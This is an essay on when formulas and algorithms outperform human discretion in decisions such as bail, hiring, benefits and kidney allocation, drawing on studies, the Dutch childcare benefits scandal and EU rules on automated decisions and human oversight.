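Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, found that even a crude formula can predict better than people do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he described an admissions committee at the University of Oregon whose ratings of graduate students correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings teachers gave those students some years later. Dawes put each student's test score, previous grades and the quality of their earlier college on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. The sum correlated at 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. He could compare only students the university had admitted, which makes predictions look worse, but this affected both the committee and the formula.

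Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. A formula built from a person's own past judgements can predict better than that person does. In one of his comparisons, people's predictions of students' grades had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while formulas that imitated those predictions achieved 0.50. Such a formula follows the person's general approach but applies it consistently.

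This argument for calculation has been tested, and a complicated product may fail the test. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have consulted about more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The article favours short rules with rounded weights, which a defendant's lawyer could check by hand.

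### What the unmeasured part can contain

The unmeasured considerations discussed so far have mostly been sympathetic ones, such as a promise, a payslip or a terminal illness. But an official may also depart from the standard result because he dislikes the claimant's accent. The same freedom lets a clerk help his cousin, which worried Weber.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence of this in *Noise* (2021), named after their word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In a 1981 study they describe, 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average prison sentence was seven years, but two judges picked at random would differ on the same case by nearly four years on average. They also asked underwriters at an insurance company to set prices for identical customers. Executives expected two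 underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Real decisions vary too. A 2007 study of American asylum courts found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while a colleague in the same building granted it to 88%. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes testing how much the facts of a case matter to a judge by checking how well researchers can predict the decision before the judge has heard the case. If they can predict it very well, the hearing probably made little difference.

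Tiredness may explain some of the variation. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost nothing during a session and recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, so tiredness or hunger is probably not the whole explanation. The evidence for prejudice is stronger because researchers can control what people see. In a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 10% of applicants with typically White names and 6.5% of those with typically Black names, although the researchers had assigned the names to the CVs at random.

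A number can correct for this kind of treatment. Until 2005, a large school district in Florida relied on teachers and parents to suggest children for its gifted programme. It then began giving every seven- and eight-year-old a short screening test. David Card and Laura Giuliano found that the proportions of poor, Black and Hispanic children in the programme rose sharply. The district had not lowered its standard; teachers had been overlooking many of these children despite knowing them personally.

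### Putting a number on a life

Putting a number on something can bring it into a decision that would otherwise ignore it. Economists often value a life saved by regulation by what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Refusing to put a price on human life can be worse than setting one, though many people find the practice distasteful. In the early 1980s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed requiring employers to label dangerous chemicals. As the economist W. Kip Viscusi tells it, officials thought life too sacred to price, so they counted only what each death would cost, mainly in lost earnings, which in effect put a low price on life. The White House budget office then objected that the rule would cost more than it was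 worth. Viscusi recalculated the benefits using the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs and got a much higher figure, and the government approved the rule.

In an essay for Boston Review, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita calls quantification perilous but essential. It makes people face trade-offs and consider costs to people in the future, and it gives opponents something definite to dispute.

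Bueno de Mesquita's main worry is which values enter the calculation. Larry Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo in the early 1990s that measured the harm of pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death. It concluded that the logic of dumping toxic waste in the country with the lowest wages was "impeccable". Bueno de Mesquita replies that counting only material costs, and adding them up without asking who bears them, is a moral choice and has nothing to do with economics.

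He also shows how a technical setting can cancel a benefit. Governments usually give future benefits less weight the further away they are. If each year of delay reduces the value by 10%, a policy that is certain to save a billion lives in 200 years is worth just under $5 million today, which would not justify spending $10 million on it. If the reduction is 2% a year, the same lives are worth over $100 trillion. The calculation includes future people at either rate, but how much that protects them depends on the rate somebody chose.

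### New York's bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will not come back to court. Bail decisions there are a convenient test of judgement because judges have one official aim and the court records whether defendants appeared.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the ages, current charges and criminal records of defendants in several hundred thousand New York cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

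A fair comparison is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this problem by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges, with similar cases, release 80. Since the court knows how all 90 behaved, the researchers can let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judges.

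In a simulation of a complete policy, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here is mainly missed court dates. The second figure matters more for this argument because it means the judges' discretion, which critics of automation want to protect, was keeping thousands of people in jail with no gain in safety or court attendance.

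A judge could reply that she had aims other than getting defendants to court. She may release a man who is likely to miss his court date because he is harmless, and jail another because she fears for his wife's safety, even though he would probably attend. Both decisions look like mistakes if they are scored on attendance alone. Kleinberg and colleagues call such aims "omitted payoffs". They checked the most obvious ones and found that the algorithm's choices reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains. Judges who cared about violence or racial equality would therefore have done better to follow it.

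The check works only for aims that leave a record. If a judge released a woman so that her children would not go into care, and the file did not mention the children, researchers could not give the judge credit for that. But some unrecorded aims are hard to defend. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges worrying about blame, which a recommendation lets them share. If so, judges without a recommendation jailed some defendants partly to protect themselves.

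### Judges who overrule the algorithm

In most courts that use such tools, judges see the algorithm's advice and may reject it, and a simulation can't show what happens then. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city on the American east coast where judges had worked with a risk score for years. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. The detailed figures come from the 2023 version of the paper, and the published version reports the same main result.

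A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more people. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. They used the records of the most lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a lottery. The second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

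On average, the judges did worse than a lottery would have. They released about 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13 people, missed court or were arrested again. If the city had drawn lots to decide whom to detain, the figure would have been about 12, and with the algorithm about 11. Jailing people did prevent some misconduct, but the judges chose the wrong people so often that they lost much of the benefit.

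The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and were also fairer between White and non-White defendants. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. These judges were no more experienced than their colleagues, overruled the algorithm just as often, and made almost the same use of the facts it already counted. Their advantage therefore seems to have come from facts it did not count.

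The researchers repeated Dawes's exercise and built a formula to imitate each group of judges. The weaker judges did worse than their formula, as Dawes would have predicted, but the better judges did better than theirs. This is rare evidence that unmeasured considerations can improve decisions even when the decisions are judged by a measured outcome, though the study's other findings reflect very poorly on human discretion.

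Several details suggest how the better judges decided. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

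The better judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If the treatment worked, some of their defendants stayed out of trouble because of it, rather than because the judge had predicted their behaviour well. The study can't fully separate these two explanations. It also could not reliably identify which individual judges were good, so it compared groups likely to contain more or fewer of them.

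The judges had little opportunity to learn about the defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the video hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked a question. The results are strong evidence against letting people overrule a formula after a quick look at a written report, but much weaker evidence against letting a judge do so after half an hour with the defendant. Grove's finding about interviews is a reason not to expect too much from the extra time.

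### Whether accuracy was the right aim

Angelova and colleagues also looked for omitted payoffs. Their results were similar when they gave more weight to serious crimes, and within every group of defendants they examined, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But they point out that bail is unusual because the law allows the judge only one aim. In sentencing, a judge may consider punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and mercy, which they say makes the effect of discretion hard to measure.

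In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove and the researcher Hideyuki Matsumi accept that people often decide badly, but deny that a machine makes the same decision with fewer errors. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed the crime, but not to how long he should spend in prison, because that depends on what punishment is for. Predicting that he will offend again can't settle the length of his sentence either, partly because his chances of reoffending depend on what happens to him in prison. Solove and Matsumi argue that when a court buys a tool that predicts reoffending, people start to discuss its accuracy and stop asking how much reoffending should matter.

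This seems right about sentencing, and it concerns something that no study of accuracy could find. For example, a benefits agency makes no factual error when it pursues a dying man for a debt he really owes. Even in bail cases, the measured outcome is less reliable than it looks, because researchers record new arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on who commits crimes. Similarly, health costs turned out to depend on who could get to a clinic.

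Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, mentions a more basic objection to bail algorithms. Jailing someone for what he might do is arguably unjust however accurate the prediction, because it does not treat him as a person who can choose not to do it. But this is an objection to the law, under which judges jailed people on such predictions long before they had algorithms. Someone who holds this view might still want the algorithm in the meantime, if it reduced the number of people jailed by 41.9%.

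Solove and Matsumi are less convincing when they defend inconsistency. They argue that a biased algorithm does more harm than a biased judge because it applies its bias to everybody, and that varied decisions may reflect real disagreement in society. Both points have some force. But social disagreement is a weak justification for what happened to the Colombian whose case went to the judge with the 5% approval rate, and a consistent bias is easier to find and correct, as the study of health-cost scores showed. Noise can also be detected without knowing the right answer. If two judges give the same offender three years and seven, at least one of them is wrong, unless the right sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

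The claim that machines rely too much on quantifiable data is also less true than it was. A language model can read a claimant's letter about a promise, or a hospice's note, and bring it to an official's attention. This may help with considerations that were left out because reading takes time. It doesn't settle how much weight a promise should have, or who is responsible if that judgment is wrong.

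They are also sceptical that people and machines decide better together, and later evidence partly supports them. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the system, which fits the 10% of bail judges.

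The research does establish that an official's experience and confidence are poor reasons to let her overrule a formula if her organisation has a legitimate aim, can check afterwards whether it achieved that aim, and has tested the formula on similar cases. Her record of past overrides would be a much better reason. Many organisations that use automated decisions don't meet these conditions. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, companies that sell automated hiring tools have never let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one that scores video interviews, the same candidate scored much higher after they digitally gave her glasses or put a bookshelf behind her.

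### How it feels to be scored

People may object to an accurate decision because of how an organisation reached it. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon tested this in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), with four laboratory experiments on 798 people and a randomised experiment on 1,654 people in a real organisation. Participants considered decisions about staff, such as promotions, and thought the procedure less fair when an algorithm made the decision than when a person made the identical one. The researchers attribute this to people feeling reduced, because they assumed the algorithm had left out their qualities and circumstances and so used less accurate information.

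That assumption is often false. Meehl's successors would say the manager knows the circumstances but uses them badly. The experiments measured what people believed about the procedure, not what it left out, so they give an organisation as much reason to explain its algorithm as to abandon it. But an explanation might not be enough for people who want someone to have considered them, not just reached the right answer about them.

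Dawes described an applicant who thought it unfair that a university had rejected her without an interview. He answered that her grades represented years of work, and that it was presumptuous to think half an hour's conversation could reveal more about her. His argument is hard to fault as a point about prediction, but it works less well for the tools that Narayanan describes, which ask applicants to pop virtual balloons or talk to a camera and ignore their past work. Narayanan thinks these tools demean people by making their chances in life depend on performing for a robot. Employers mostly use them to hire shop and call-centre staff, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them.

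## Ways of keeping unmeasured considerations in a decision

An organisation can accept that a formula predicts better than its staff and still want its decisions to take account of a promise or a terminal illness. It can measure more, set minimum standards, revise the target over time, let staff depart from the formula's result, or leave the whole decision to them. How well each of these works depends on whether the consideration is unmeasured because the data cost too much to collect, because only a poor proxy exists, or because it is not a quantity.

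### Measuring more, including moral views

Measuring more works best when only cost has prevented it, as with fortnightly earnings in robodebt. It can also improve a proxy, as it did when researchers replaced health costs with chronic conditions.

Some researchers have tried to measure moral views as well. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) deals with kidney exchanges, which help patients who have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't suit them. An exchange matches these patient-donor pairs so that each donor can give to another pair's patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the algorithm then picks one arbitrarily.

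The researchers asked 100 people online which facts about a patient a kidney policy should consider. Age had the most support (80 for, 10 against), followed by behaviour that affects health, such as drinking (53 for, 5 against), and general health (44 for, 9 against). Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and either were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

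A statistical model turned these choices into a score *p* for each type of patient, so that the chance of people choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people would choose the healthy patient. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving that patient four times as important. They also hadn't asked people to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two of one type or three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their program finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the plan with the highest total score among those that achieve it.

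In five-year simulations, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order hardly changed the results. This is reassuring, because a ranking is easier to defend than an exact weight.

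The survey also left out whether a patient had dependants, though eighteen people thought a policy should consider it. The researchers kept only the three most popular answers, so a father of small children counted the same as a man with no family. They presented the study as a proof of concept and wanted patients, donors and doctors to take part in any real version.

Later work raises doubts about whether people have stable weights to report. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same people in ten sessions to choose who should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices. When a choice was controversial, people changed their answers roughly 10% to 18% of the time. A designer who asks only once will therefore record some temporary answers as settled values.

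Collecting more data can also harm people. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry into fraud policy, found that digital tools had contributed to a growing demand for data and that the government had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used that data.

Measuring more does little to keep rights in a decision. A survey can show that most people would put heavy drinkers last, but not whether a heavy drinker has a claim to an equal chance. Most of the people Freedman and colleagues surveyed did not accept race as a reason to favour a patient, and the researchers left race out entirely instead of giving it a small weight.

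### Floors and vetoes

A rule against considering race places an absolute limit on a decision. An organisation can write such limits in advance, as minimum requirements, or give someone a veto over particular cases. Neither method requires measuring the consideration it protects. For example, a benefits agency can require an official to speak to the claimant before a debt notice goes out. The agency then only has to check whether the conversation took place, without working out what it is worth.

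This makes floors the most natural protection for rights and promises. They can also compensate for a poor measure, since a hospital that can't score kindness can still recognise neglect. They help least when information is missing, because an official who never sees the letter that made a promise can't tell that the agency has broken it.

Floors can also conflict. Suppose the agency promises to speak to every claimant and to settle every case within a week. With 1,000 cases a week and half an hour for each conversation, it needs 500 hours, but its ten officials, working 40 hours each, have only 400. The agency must either hire more people or weigh the two promises against each other despite having set floors.

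A veto is more flexible, but it can only stop something. An official can use it to block a false debt, but not to find a widow who never applied for a benefit she was owed. Using a veto also makes an official look less productive if her manager counts closed files. An agency that wants officials to use their vetoes should leave blocked cases out of that count and check a sample of them in case an official is protecting her friends.

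### Revising the target as conditions change

A proxy can be the right target at first and become the wrong one later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined what happens if a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. Their method depends on each attribute's "sensitivity", meaning how much people gain from a little more of it, divided by how much of the shared resource that increase uses. The designer should always include the most sensitive attributes in the proxy.

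In their example of a website that recommends content, the sensitivity of an attribute with value *s* works out as 1 ÷ 2*s*, so it falls as the attribute rises. If the proxy can hold only two attributes, the designer's choice changes as follows:

| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Their sensitivity | Diversity and well-being (each) | Their sensitivity | What the proxy should contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
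| Start | 2.00 | 0.250 | 6.78 | 0.074 | Revenue and engagement |
| Highest utility | 5.00 | 0.100 | 5.00 | 0.100 | Nothing, because the machine should stop |
| Too far | 5.83 | 0.086 | 4.00 | 0.125 | Diversity and well-being |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the current state, any rise in a proxy chosen this way is a real gain. If the designer updates the proxy before the machine has moved far, these gains accumulate.

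The guarantee can stop applying before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 3 and well-being is at 8.54, for a utility of 17.54. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no two are more sensitive than the rest. The solution is to put the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy and hold the others constant. Trading well-being for revenue until both reach 6.40 raises utility to 18.81, and repeating this with other pairs eventually reaches the maximum of 20.

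These results need strong assumptions. The machine must never destroy something unless doing so improves the proxy. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and leave them able to change its target. The designer has to know which attributes are most sensitive, but she only needs to rank them, which is less demanding than scoring everything. Once the machine has gone too far, she has to put well-being into the proxy. That would be harder than switching the machine off, since she probably left well-being out because she couldn't measure it.

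Organisations are often too slow to revise a faulty proxy. Robodebt sent out thousands of letters each week, but officials took years to abandon the income averaging behind them. Even prompt revision works better for correcting a proxy than for protecting a right, because a better target next year does not give a hearing to a woman whose money the agency took this year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

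Critics of automation often recommend discretion because it can help in individual cases. The Netherlands deliberately left discretion out of a benefits law, then tried to restore it.

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare but must pay part of the cost themselves. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause to let the tax administration's benefits department depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, the cabinet effectively argued that the department should operate "like a machine" because it paid so many benefits.

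When the department later investigated childminding agencies for fraud, it took an "all or nothing" approach to the parents who used them. Suppose a mother received a €10,000 allowance but could not account for a tenth of her own contribution. A law professor told the inquiry that the department could have reclaimed a tenth of the allowance, or €1,000. Instead it would reclaim all €10,000. If it suspected malice or gross negligence, it would also refuse her a personal repayment plan, so she would have to pay about €417 a month for two years. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes.

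Under a 2013 plan, the department also received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recover each year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. The 2024 inquiry concluded that such arrangements had encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none. Demands for toughness from politicians and journalists also contributed, as did the software that selected applications for checking, which used nationality in a way that the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory.

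Officials may have had more room for leniency than they used. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the department to reduce allowances case by case, although he thought its stricter reading of the law was also arguable. The highest administrative court upheld the strict approach for years, then ruled in October 2019 that it conflicted with general administrative law, even though Parliament had not added a hardship clause in the meantime.

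### What the hardship clause changed

Parliament passed a remedy in July 2020. *Wet hardheidsaanpassing Awir* (Staatsblad, 2020) requires the department to weigh the interests of the people its decisions affect, unless another legal rule limits this. The harm to them must not be out of proportion to the decision's purpose. Officials must therefore recognise a disproportionate result, but they don't have to score it.

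The act also widens the hardship clause. Previously, the finance minister could relieve serious unfairness only for groups of people and only under a few named provisions. The minister can now also make policy rules for particular cases and for any part of the benefits legislation.

The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the government's explanation of the bill, describes how this works. The department forwards a parent's request to the finance ministry, which considers whether lawmakers would have prevented the result if they had foreseen it. If so, the ministry publishes a new rule, and the department applies it to her and anyone in the same position. Officials can't use the clause to set aside a condition that lawmakers chose deliberately. A parent can't appeal against the ministry's refusal, but she can still appeal against the demand for money.

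The clause therefore gives the official who reads the file little new discretion. It turns an unforeseen hardship into another rule, which helps prevent favouritism but takes time. It might not have stopped the scandal. In 2011 the responsible minister told parliament that parents had to repay even if a childminding agency had deceived them, because the law made them responsible for their own applications. A ministry with this view could have refused parents' hardship requests on the same grounds.

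The standard for applying the clause is also high. De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, a Dutch law firm, considered the case of a widow who had to repay housing benefit because of a delayed payment. It called the repayment a bitter pill but judged that her circumstances did not meet the legal standard.

The act created a separate scheme for older cases. An advisory committee had proposed reopening only decisions involving at least €10,000 a year, but the cabinet set the threshold at €1,500 because a smaller sum can hurt a poor family just as badly. The cabinet expected the recovery operation to take two years. In February 2024, however, Dutch News reported in *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple was still trying to get their children back from foster care. The 2024 inquiry warned that the causes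 of the scandal were still in place and recommended a right to personal contact with the government.

### The right to be an exception

The Dutch clause puts the burden on the parent to show that her case is unusual. Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan would shift much of that burden to the organisation. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), they point out that adding one record to an algorithm's training data may completely change the rule it learns, and that each possible rule fails for a different and often unpredictable set of people. They therefore argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a person it could seriously harm. The decision-maker should consider how closely the assessment is tailored to the person, how uncertain it is, and how much damage a mistake would do, without requiring the person to prove that the rule was wrong about them.

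Suppose a fraud score is right about 95 of every 100 parents it flags. Phoning all 100 would take ten minutes from each of the five innocent parents, but cancelling their allowances could leave each of those five families with a bill for €10,000, so the agency should find out more before it cancels anything. Requiring more evidence for more harmful actions works well when information is missing or proxies are poor, but it does less to protect rights that everybody has, because a parent's right to a hearing doesn't depend on her case being an exception.

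People also tend to see too many exceptions, as the bail judges' overrides suggest. Requiring officials to give reasons may restrain them from making too many, and it gives the person affected something to dispute. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says institutions require reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to error, even though nobody expects them to describe their own thinking accurately.

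The chapter also describes a mistake that a stated reason would have exposed. An assessor was filling in a form that helped decide whether a sick person qualified for a caregiver, and recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. If the decision letter had had to mention healthy feet, the recipient would have seen the error immediately. A standard sentence such as "your income records do not match" would be much less useful, since it is true of every false debt in a scheme like robodebt.

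### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

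Courts have made it harder for organisations to avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve each result. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough.

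The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

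In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban's effect will depend largely on how much a manager has to do before the decision counts as hers. If she confirms 100 dismissals in an hour, she takes part in every decision but spends only about 36 seconds on each.

### What reviewers need

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. They struggle to tell good advice from bad, and they follow bad advice and reject good advice. He argued that promising oversight can make things worse, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and leaves the reviewer to take the blame. He wanted agencies to show,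 before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that their form of oversight works.

Later experiments mostly support his pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time.

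Experience does not solve the problem. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Some put what they took to be their employer's interests ahead of fairness, so formal permission to override a system may achieve little unless the employer makes clear that it wants people to use that permission.

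The same difficulty occurs in real offices. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They reportedly lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction, or assumed that the computer was objective. More time seems to help, since Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) that people were less likely to stick to an AI system's wrong prediction when they had longer to think.

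Reviewers also do better when they know something the program doesn't. Staff who take calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hear the caller's account and see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) reports that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. This is better evidence than most laboratory studies, because the decisions were real and nobody had told the staff about the fault.

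Awareness of past failures may help too. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that Dutch citizens followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this among 1,345 Dutch civil servants they tested shortly after the childcare scandal. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert, in which case the effect may fade.

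An agency could test its reviewers by adding files with known mistakes to their normal work. If they catch only three out of 20, their review is a weak safeguard, whatever the written procedure requires.

### Leaving some decisions to people

If reviewers can't reliably correct a program, an organisation can leave the decision to a person instead. Weizenbaum's reason for this was that someone has to answer for judging another person. The textbook chapter on legitimacy argues, more practically, that automating a decision requires settling all the criteria in advance, while a person can notice a fact nobody expected and ask what the rule was meant to achieve. A person can also collect missing information, question a poor proxy and listen to someone who claims a right, so this option can deal with every kind of unmeasured consideration.

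Having an official review each allowance is expensive. The Dutch benefits department pays more than seven million allowances a year to 5.3 million households. Spending half an hour on each would take 3.5 million hours, or the work of about 2,200 full-time officials. Families would wait longer for their money, and a mother whose allowance arrives late might lose her childcare place and then her job. According to the government's explanation of the 2020 act, most recipients were satisfied with the automated service.

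Decisions would also become less consistent. The textbook chapter gives two reasons why this is unjust. People in the same position are treated differently without good reason, and nobody can plan her life around a decision she can't predict. An asylum seeker whose chances depend on which judge hears the case suffers both harms.

A sensible compromise is to automate decisions in people's favour and have officials make the ones that could ruin them. But the Dutch system also shows a danger in automatic approval. In its early years, the department paid applicants first and sometimes checked their claims up to five years later. Parents received money quickly, spent it, and then faced large demands for repayment. Some checks therefore have to come before payment, even though they cause delay.

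Giving a decision to people does not guarantee that they will make it well. Dutch officials checked the selected applications by hand, yet parents could still lose a whole year's allowance over a small administrative error. An agency that takes a decision away from a computer but keeps the same target for recovering money may get much the same result at greater cost.

Sometimes a government can avoid the decision instead. Dutch ministers spent years preparing to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would no longer receive large advances they might have to repay. They gave up the plan in 2018. The 2024 inquiry recommended abolishing the whole benefits system. A flat payment to every family would need no income check and so could not create this kind of debt, but it would send public money to families who don't need it.
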